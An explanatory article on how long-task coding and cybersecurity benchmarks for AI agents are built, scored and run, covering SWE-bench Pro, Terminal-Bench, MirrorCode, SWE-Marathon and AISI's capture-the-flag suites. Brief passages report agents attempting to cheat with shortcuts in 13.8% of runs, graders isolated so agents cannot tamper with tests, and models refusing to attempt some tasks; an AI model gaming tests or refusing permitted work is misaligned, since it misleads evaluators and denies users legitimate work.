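# Benchmarks for long coding and cybersecurity tasks: how they are built, who runs them and what they measure

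## What a long-task benchmark consists of

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's work on them. The tasks in a long-task benchmark would take a skilled programmer or security specialist hours, days or weeks, such as rebuilding a large program in another language. The model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next until it stops or runs out of time. AI companies publish scores from these benchmarks when they release models, and outside researchers use them to judge how much work a model can do unsupervised.

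The length of a run can be measured in commands, minutes or the amount of text processed, but all of these depend on the agent as well as the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that keeps failing can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. The paper calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier work, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from errors. Benchmark builders often use a cruder measure, the time a skilled human would need.

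### One task from prompt to score

In an invented example, a small public library records its loans with a program that keeps everything in one text file. When two desks write to the file at the same time, loans disappear. The task is to move the existing records into a database that both desks can write to at once, without losing any records or changing the output of any existing command. A programmer new to the code might need two days.

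The task statement consists of that description and the names of the relevant files. It gives the wanted result and leaves the method open, but it has to mention everything that will count towards the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, gives an example of a task that didn't, from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The task required a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in one particular place, so an agent could write a correct script and still fail.

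The environment is the computer the agent works on, usually a container, which is a sealed-off software setup that starts in the same state for every attempt. Here it holds the library program, a sample of old loan records, programming tools and a few visible tests. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format for 20 large software tasks, with internet access decided task by task. Each task also has a human-written solution, hidden from the agent, that must pass to show that the task is possible. An agent that does nothing must fail.

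A language model only produces text. The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software that carries out the commands in that text. When the model writes a command to list the library program's files, the scaffold runs it and returns the list. The model then opens the storage code, rewrites it, runs the visible tests and tries again after two fail. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. Desai and colleagues measured a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt for GPT-5.5 in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another.

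A token is a word or a piece of one, and the token budget is the most text that an agent may read and write in one attempt. Reading uses nearly all of it, because the scaffold sends the accumulated record back to the model at every step. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens in the SWE-Marathon runs. Many benchmarks limit time instead of tokens, or limit both. Desai and colleagues gave agents between two and ten hours, depending on the task, and did not tell them how long they had.

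Suppose the library agent has a budget of 20 million tokens and reports that the job is done after using 11 million. A grader (or "verifier") then checks the work. It can be a person or another model with written criteria, but for code it is usually a program that runs tests. This one runs 40 hidden tests inside the container: 25 on the old commands, 10 on the transfer of records and 5 on simultaneous writing. The agent's own report doesn't affect the grade. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

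The library agent passes all 25 tests on old commands, nine of the ten on the transfer and none on simultaneous writing. Its score depends on the scoring rule, and is zero under the all-or-nothing rule that most coding benchmarks use.

### Ways of counting success

Partial credit is the alternative. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each task into subtasks, give each subtask a score *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*, and take the weighted average:

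R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

With three equally weighted subtasks, the library attempt earns (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.63. The choice of scoring rule can change a headline figure a great deal. On the 46 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest model, Grok 4.5, averaged 0.51. In the same attempts, it solved 28.3% of the tasks if a score of 0.95 is enough to count as solved, and 19.6% if only 1.0 counts.

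Security testers use partial credit too. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) scored agents by the checkpoints they reached in security puzzles, and the best of ten models reached 35% of them on average. Partial credit is useful when tasks are very hard. Ten of Li and colleagues' 17 models solved nothing at the strict threshold, so a table of full solutions could not have ranked those ten. However, the weights are a matter of judgement, and a repair to a library's loan system could score 63% even if its two desks still overwrite each other's loans.

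Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so careful testers repeat each task. The simplest measure is the average pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of all attempts that succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the early coding benchmark HumanEval, used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

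Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of completing the library task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A tester could truthfully report 83%, 30% or 0.2% for the same agent and task.

In practice nobody knows the true 30%. Testers run *n* attempts, count *c* successes and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would have qualified:

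pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*. Three successes in ten attempts make 45 possible pairs. Of these, 24 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 53%, and three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 7%. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

Because of that averaging, one cannot calculate the published pass^5 by raising a published average to the fifth power. An agent that always solves three tasks in ten and never the other seven scores 30% on every one of these measures, whatever *k* is. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and independent attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In that analysis, an agent's attempts at a given task all ended the same way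 in 83% of cases (the match with the figure above is a coincidence), compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

The gap can still be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time. Rankings also changed with the measure: GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average pass rate but second on solving a task in all 20 attempts. The right measure depends on the use. If a test can reliably pick out the one good program among five, pass@5 fairly describes what a user gets. For a customer-service agent, pass^k is more appropriate. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, which is an argument for reporting pass@k in security work.

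### Why length matters

If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Thirty steps is realistic, since the 2,518 agent runs studied in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averaged 28 steps on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and 33 on Terminal-Bench.

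Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to a given level. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 95% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after about 14 steps, and at 99%, after about 69. An improvement of four percentage points, which might look small on a short test, makes the feasible task about five times as long.

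The calculation is only a first approximation, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. It treats every error as fatal, whereas agents can notice and repair their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that newer models adapted to mistakes where an older one had repeated the failing action. How often agents recover seems to depend heavily on the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. The figure was 72% on SWE-bench, where failing tests and error messages expose a fault even if the agent's own reasoning misses it, and 19% on Terminal-Bench, where feedback was poorer. In the library example, an agent that garbles the dates of old loans will probably recover if a visible test compares dates. Without such a test, it may build the rest of its work on the garbled dates.

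The sum also assumes that the chance of an error stays constant, and this fails in the other direction. In the SWE-bench runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar in a much simpler setting, in which models kept a running total of numbers looked up in a list. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, although models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Zhao compared short and long versions of a checkable task on two open models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Models seem to fail long tasks more often than the extra chances for error would explain.

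Researchers have not settled whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk per minute of human working time roughly fitted the data METR uses to estimate time horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time). In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton pointed to a falling one. Zhao's objection also applies to the falling rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces the same curve. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't show by themselves whether the risk falls during a task.

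### From short puzzles to long projects

Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly consisted of self-contained problems that could be solved in a few lines. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs that programmers had actually made. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had resolved a reported issue and also altered the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each repair, and kept the 2,294 cases in which the repair made at least one failing test pass. A model receives the issue and the project's code and produces an edit, which succeeds if it passes those tests without breaking the tests of existing behaviour. The best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that models had gone from 40% to above 80% within a year on SWE-bench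 Verified, a vetted selection of the tasks. That selection also turned out to have flaws.

Security benchmarks took their format from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve self-contained puzzles. Each puzzle hides a string of text, the flag, that proves the solution, so a program can grade an answer by comparing two strings. Researchers had begun to test language-model agents on such puzzles by 2023, when *Language agents as hackers* appeared, according to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026). *Cybench* (2024) gathered 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Many were too hard for agents at the time, so the benchmark also breaks each task into subtasks. Without that guidance, the agents solved only tasks that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less. Much of the later progress came from scaffolds. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*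 (2026) reports that adding one improved results on these benchmarks more than moving to the next generation of model.

As models improved, builders lengthened the tasks. Desai and colleagues estimate that their tasks would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. Agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, and none of the 13 combinations of model and scaffold tested in 2026 succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. Builders of security benchmarks similarly moved from single puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a sequence of steps.

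### Who runs the test

Developer-run testing is done by the company that made the model, and independent testing is done by anyone else. Policy writers often call these first-party and third-party testing, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) places second-party testing, by evaluators the developer hires, between them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets a stricter standard for independence, under which the tester should have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

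When a developer tests its own model on someone else's benchmark, the result is still developer-run. For example, *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, gives a score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an outside benchmark, with the official scaffold, the official tests and one attempt at each of 89 tasks. One table can also mix first-party and third-party scores. Several of the researchers behind Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench work at Tencent, and the 17 models they tested include Tencent's Hy3. By the convention of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), the Hy3 score is first-party and the scores for other companies' models are third-party. Hy3 solved one of 46 tasks, so there is little sign of favouritism. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every published score as first-party or third-party and marking those that only the developer has reported.

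According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), outside tests give developers additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators are independent in the simple sense that they did not make the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more sceptical, because the practice still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

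## Coding benchmarks with automatically checked results

Coding benchmarks are usually graded by a program. To build a long one, benchmark builders need tasks that take a person days, have a known solution, and produce results a program can check. Open-source software is an obvious source because its developers publish their code, their tests and the record of every change. But AI companies train models on the same public code, so a model may have already seen the answer, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmark builders make long tasks in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much human work they need and how well they keep the answer from the agent.

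### Changes from real repositories

The easiest way to build such a benchmark is to reuse a change that programmers have already made, as SWE-bench did with fixes to Python projects. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, uses the same method and the same kind of tests for larger changes. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical reference solution in SWE-bench Pro at about 107 lines of code, compared with about 33 in SWE-bench Verified.

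The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (a repository is a project's code and its change history). Scale Labs took the 731 tasks in the public set from projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Scale expects this to deter AI companies from training on the code. A private set has 276 tasks from the unpublished code of 18 startups.

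A licence is only a legal deterrent, and outsiders can't easily check whether it worked. Private code gives better protection, but outsiders can't inspect tasks built from it. Neither measure helps if the answer is in the agent's own container. In one common setup, agents could read the project's full history, which may include the later repair. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a fix that hides the history until grading and blocks access to GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects.

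The best score is hard to determine. In June 2026 Wombatech, a site that tracked results on the benchmark, listed three candidates: 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, 59.1% for GPT-5.4 on Scale's public leaderboard, and 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the private set. The public and private scores belong to different models, so the 12-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of contamination. As of mid-September, according to the software vendor Morph, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had no entry. Auditors have also found errors in the benchmark's graders.

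### Version upgrades

A single change is rarely more than a few days' work, so Xu and colleagues base each task on the difference between two consecutive releases of a project. The agent receives the older release and must add what the newer one introduced. The researchers looked for projects with at least 1,000 stars (endorsements from GitHub users), five or more releases, activity through 2025 and good release notes. The final set has 115 upgrades from 17 repositories in five programming languages. The median upgrade changed about 3,700 lines across 51 files.

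Release notes are too vague to grade against. If they mention a new export feature, programmers may give the function different names, but the tests can call only one. Xu and colleagues therefore rewrote each upgrade as a "roadmap" with a median of five targets. Each target specifies the names, parameters, default values and error behaviour that the tests rely on, and leaves the implementation to the agent. This makes the grading fairer, but the agent doesn't have to decide what to build, which is a large part of a developer's job.

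Agents of three strengths then attempted every task. When an attempt failed, the researchers worked out whether the instructions or the agent had caused the failure, and fixed the instructions where necessary. They kept a task only if models of different strengths scored differently on it.

The defence against contamination is fairly weak. Xu and colleagues deleted later versions from each project's history and blocked access to the original repository, so an agent can't look up the answer. But the newer release is also public, so the agent's underlying model may have seen it in training. The researchers did at least choose repositories that earlier benchmarks had not used.

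Each agent had two hours per task and a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 came first among 13 models, completing 39.1% of the upgrades. This figure is now out of date, as Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Opus 5.5 solves 64.8% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for Opus 4.8.

### Rebuilding a program without its source

*MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. The new program must print exactly what the original prints on a large set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. Without those hidden tests, an agent could pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

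This design avoids the problem of the vague release notes, because correctness is defined by the original program's behaviour. It also produces very large tasks. One target, gotree, is a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Another attempt, on one of the largest programs, ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

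All but three of the targets are open to the public, so the models have probably seen many of the originals in training. Epoch AI tested whether models had memorised the code. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they did show signs of having memorised. If success depended mainly on memorisation, one would expect the opposite, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helps. Agents also have to write in a prescribed language, which may be Ada when the original was in Go, and this presumably makes remembered code less useful.

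The current leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs, each in two languages, and allows each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. The original study used all 25 programs, with a budget of 1 billion tokens for all but the large ones. Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. It says the benchmark is not fully solved.

### Tasks by expert authors

The most laborious way to create tasks is to have specialists write each one. Eleven software engineers wrote the 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon. One task is to translate Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers, from the language Go into Rust, and the grader runs about 3,600 tests on the result. Other tasks are to write a C compiler, build a working copy of the chat service Slack, and speed up part of the protein-folding program AlphaFold 3.

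These tasks need different kinds of tests. Desai and colleagues check the C compiler by compiling 896 programs with it and with an existing compiler, then comparing how the compiled programs behave. For code that must be fast, they test whether it is correct and then time it. On four of the copied products, a second AI agent also operates the finished interface with mouse and keyboard. The final score is the lower of the two results, so a chat service with a broken interface fails even if the rest of it works perfectly.

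Having experts write the tasks doesn't by itself prevent contamination. Kubernetes is one of the best-known open-source projects, and 14 of the 20 tasks allow internet access. Desai and colleagues focused mostly on preventing shortcuts during the attempt. Before accepting a task, they told an agent to cheat on it and closed any loophole it found. In the real runs, agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts.

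No configuration passed 30% in the launch test. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all at least one generation behind the current ones, so this figure too dates from mid-2026 and probably understates what agents can do now.

Proximal gives agents even longer in its FrontierSWE benchmark. The first version had 17 tasks, according to Desai and colleagues. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all the tasks. The second version, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, a limit of 20 hours and five attempts per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the tasks include a rewrite of the version-control program git in the language Zig, a model that decodes speech from brain recordings, and a weather-forecasting model.

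Other builders have gone further to make sure that no answer exists in public. DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and the solutions are never contributed to the projects concerned, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. For *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from 958 university assignments and changed the names of files and functions, and even the background stories, so that a model could not match the text to something it had read. They wrote the tests from the requirements alone, because tests based on the solution might accept only programs that resemble it.

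### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Contributors to Terminal-Bench write tasks that an agent can complete from a command line, including programming, system administration, scientific computing and chip design. Version 1.0 came out in May 2025 with 80 tasks. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presented version 2.0, a set of 89 harder tasks on which no agent at the time scored above 65%. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the tasks. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

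At that level a benchmark approaches saturation, where models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only 4.9 points apart on version 2.1, but 12.7 points apart on version 3.0, which appeared in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. Terminal-Bench reported a top score of 34.4% at launch, by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The current version, 4.0, followed in August with 66 tasks. The maintainers removed eight tasks: two because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions had become public, and two for quality or compatibility problems. They also fixed 19 others and raised the time limit to eight hours for every task. With the new limit, top models rarely ran out of time. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 64.8%. In a more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench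 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%.

The best score has therefore nearly doubled since July, although not all of the rise comes from better models. Fable 5, for example, scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. The maintainers now number their releases so that users know how a change affects old results. Testers must run the agents again if the first digit changes, but if only the second digit changes, just the grader is different and they can use it to regrade stored work. Regrading is possible because the grader runs in a separate container, on files copied from the agent's container after the attempt. The separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

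Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access. The maintainers tell agents not to search for solutions to their task, and say this instruction is surprisingly effective. They also put a marker string in the public files to ask AI companies not to train on them. Both measures depend on agents and AI companies cooperating, and the leaked solutions to two tasks show that this protection is limited.

Low launch scores like these are partly a design choice. The call for contributions to Terminal-Bench 3.0 set a target that the best models should solve at most 30% of the tasks at release. Feng and colleagues tested their candidate assignments on OpenAI's agent Codex and discarded those it handled well. On the 20 that remained, the best agent passed 16.7% of attempts. A launch score of 17% or 34% is therefore a poor measure of how much real programming work AI can do, and is more useful as a baseline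 for later models on the same tasks.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

If an attempt must pass every test to count as a success, the gotree attempt that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests is a failure. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, and most users of the program would probably agree. Some tasks have no natural point of completion. In one SWE-Marathon task, an agent must train a small language model to score at least 0.45 on a test of following instructions, and a score of 0.44 gets no credit. FrontierSWE avoids such cut-offs by scoring each attempt between 0 and 100%.

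Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has the most developed partial-credit system among these benchmarks. Its tasks cover areas such as satellite images, robotics and games. Some graded subtasks are simple conditions, such as whether a service responds. Others are scored on a sliding scale. For example, an agent that has to reproduce a published measurement gets full marks if its result is close enough, and fewer as the error grows. In many tasks the agent can see some easy checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden cases with missing values, renamed fields or rotated images, so an agent can't earn it by tailoring its program to the visible examples.

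Li and colleagues recorded 782 attempts, one per model and task. Only 50 reached 0.95, the threshold for solving a task. Another 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. An all-or-nothing rule would give these last two groups the same score. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks, but it averaged 0.25 and once reached 0.94. The average attempt lasted 88.9 minutes out of the 90 allowed, so some of the near-misses are probably due more to the time limit than to the model's ability.

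The two rules often rank models differently. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Xu and colleagues publish both scores for RoadmapBench. Their "resolved rate" counts an upgrade only if every target passes. Their "completion score" is the weighted share of targets that pass in each upgrade, averaged across upgrades.

| Model | Upgrades completed | Resolved rate | Average credit on the rest | Completion score |
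|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 of 115 | 20.9% | 0.291 | 0.439 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 of 115 | 18.3% | 0.371 | 0.486 |

The fourth column is calculated from the others. Gemini's completion score of 0.439 over 115 upgrades equals about 50.5 upgrades' worth of credit. Its 24 completed upgrades account for 24 of that, which leaves 26.5 for the other 91, or 0.291 each. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives 34.9 over 94 unfinished upgrades, or 0.371 each. Gemini ranks higher under all-or-nothing grading because it completed more upgrades. DeepSeek ranks higher under partial credit because it got further on the upgrades it did not finish.

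A second run could easily reverse the order of these two models, because only three upgrades separate them on the strict measure and each had only one attempt. But the same pattern appears in *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro fully solved more tasks than Qwen3.6-Plus (14.3% against 9.8%) and scored lower for partial progress (43.6% against 47.5%).

A serious weakness of partial credit is that it can hide damage to existing software. In LongCLI-Bench, Feng and colleagues ran separate tests on whether an agent had broken anything that used to work. Every model scored above 98% with partial credit, but only between 70% and 88% when an attempt had to pass every such test. Up to three attempts in ten therefore broke something, and a company that deploys the code would care far more about this strict score than the partial one.

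A finished part of a task may be useless without the parts it depends on, so LoopsBench treats each task as a graph of units, with links showing which units need which others. Each unit has its own tests. The benchmark's 112 tasks contain more than 5,300 units in total and come from university courses, series of changes to open-source projects, and lines of research in which later papers build on earlier ones.

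Suppose the library from the earlier example wants four things: a new database (unit A), the transfer of old records into it (B), safe simultaneous writing (C), and a report of overdue books that draws on both the transferred records and the new loans (D). B and C each depend on A, and D depends on B and C. An agent completes A, B and D but not C. With equal weights, ordinary partial credit gives it three quarters. In LoopsBench the tests for D don't count until both B and C pass, so the agent gets credit only for A and B. In symbols, if V is the set of all units, E the set of links and C_t the set of units complete at time *t*, the units that can earn credit next are

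R_t = { v in V but not in C_t, such that every u with a link (u, v) in E is in C_t }

The grader also keeps testing completed units, so it records a failure if the agent later breaks the database while working on simultaneous writing. The agent can work in any order and read the tests, but nobody tells it which unit currently counts.

Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the best result on LoopsBench, 25.0%, with an outer program that kept it working after it would otherwise have stopped. Without that program, it scored 17.0%. Li, Fang and colleagues also used Opus 4.7 to write the task instructions from the reference solutions, and it is unclear whether this gave the model an advantage. The graph is also a simplification designed by people, and it cannot represent a project in which the developer sensibly discards a unit halfway through.

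All-or-nothing grading seems the better guide for anyone who wants to hand over a job and use the result. Partial credit is still useful for tasks that almost no model completes. Reporting both, as Xu and colleagues do, requires no extra runs.

### Few long tasks or many short ones

Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so benchmarks that use them have few tasks. The table shows how much a single task can change a benchmark's score.

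| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Time limit per attempt | Effect of one task on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadmapBench | 115 | 1 | 2 hours | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 5 | 8 hours | 1.5 points |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 1 | 1.5 hours | 2.2 points |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 | 20 hours | 2.9 points |
| MirrorCode leaderboard | 30 | 3 | 7 days | 3.3 points |
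| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5 | 2 to 10 hours | 5.0 points |

On the public set of SWE-bench Pro, one task moves the score by 0.14 points.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited amount of testing would give. Desai and colleagues calculate it as

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed and *n* is the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its 100 attempts on SWE-Marathon has a standard error of 4.6 points. For a score of 59% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with one attempt at each, it is 1.8 points.

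The formula assumes that the 100 attempts are independent, but they consist of five attempts at each of 20 tasks. If an agent got the same result on every attempt at a task, the four repeats would add no information, so the effective number of attempts would be 20 and the standard error would be 10.2 points. The actual standard error is between the formula's result and 10.2 points. If attempts on SWE-Marathon are as alike as those in METR's repeated runs, it is about 8.3 points.

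Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 7.8 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. A different 20 might have suited the agent better or worse. Using the same 100 attempts on 100 different tasks would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points. For a given number of attempts, more tasks are therefore better than more repeats for estimating how an agent would do on other work of the same kind. Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent the agent is, and they do reduce the error if the question is only about those 20 tasks.

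Published margins of error often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Snorkel AI reports margins of 3.1 points for Opus 5.5 and 2.9 points for Sonnet 5.5, which scores three points lower, but these reflect variation between runs on the same 66 tasks. A comparison between two agents is somewhat more reliable than either score alone, because both agents attempt the same tasks and a hard task tends to lower both scores. Still, Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs per task can't establish small differences between agents.

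Partial credit also makes the average score more precise, because scores spread between 0 and 1 vary less than scores of exactly 0 or 1 with the same average. MirrorCode's average is less precise than its 30 leaderboard tasks would imply. The tasks are 15 programs in two languages each, and an agent that can rebuild a program in Go has a better chance of rebuilding it in Ada, so the number of independent tasks is closer to 15 than 30.

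High costs keep builders from simply writing more long tasks. Running Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost $4,700 for 330 attempts, or about $14 each. In SWE-Marathon, a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars and a full round of testing tens of thousands. If each of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks cost $2,600, as the MirrorCode attempt did, running them all once would cost $1.9 million. Desai and colleagues recommend their benchmark for occasional tests of the strongest models and acknowledge that groups with small budgets may be unable to use it.

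Short tasks give more precise scores than long ones, but they measure a different ability. A score on 731 repairs of about a hundred lines is little evidence of whether an agent can keep a project of several weeks in order, and the errors that build up over a long task may never appear in a short one. In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench Challenges, each of which is a benchmark with one task that would take a team of experts months. Success is strong evidence that an agent can complete that project, but one task is not enough to estimate how it would do on the next.

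## Security benchmarks built from single tasks

Many security benchmarks use short tasks that each test a separate skill. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or input that takes advantage of it. Finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit for it and repairing it are different jobs, and a model can be much better at one than another. Public tests cover these jobs unevenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks. Most of them measure exploit development, and only one was explicitly about defence.

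### Capture-the-flag suites

Cybench, the set of 40 contest puzzles, went out of date quickly. Its public leaderboard ranks models by the share of puzzles they solve without the guiding subtasks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) gave 55% as the best score. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, solved every puzzle, and so did Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic then stopped treating Cybench as informative about the strongest models, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of its April system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model). Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, partly because it was so good at developing exploits.

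OpenAI uses part of another public collection, NYU CTF Bench, and usually reports results only for the hardest tier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports pass@12, so its results are not comparable with Cybench scores, which are averages over single attempts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own, larger suite, which had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by July. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI calls them "narrow" because each tests a specific skill in a self-contained setting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This also limits contamination but rules out outside checks, as with SWE-bench Pro's private set.

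AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need. For comparisons over time, it uses a subset of 70 tasks, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The subset has 18 tasks for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices (one to three years), 19 for practitioners (three to ten years) and eight for experts (over ten years). The labels are approximate, and in the Trends Report (December 2025) an apprentice had less than one year of experience.

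Models improved quickly on all tiers. They completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

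Within weeks, AISI published a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that gave a lower figure for Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the expert-tier averages as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Neither Digital Watch nor AISI's posts of May and July explain why the Mythos Preview figure fell from 73%. A different version of the model is an unlikely cause. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model), but it was stronger, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) says that AISI's earlier reports had not used it.

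The drop may be too small to need a special explanation. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which would be five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks. If that is how AISI calculated them, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times, and the earlier 73% would be 77 successes. Chance, or a change to one or two tasks, could easily produce differences of three or five successes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better at these tasks.

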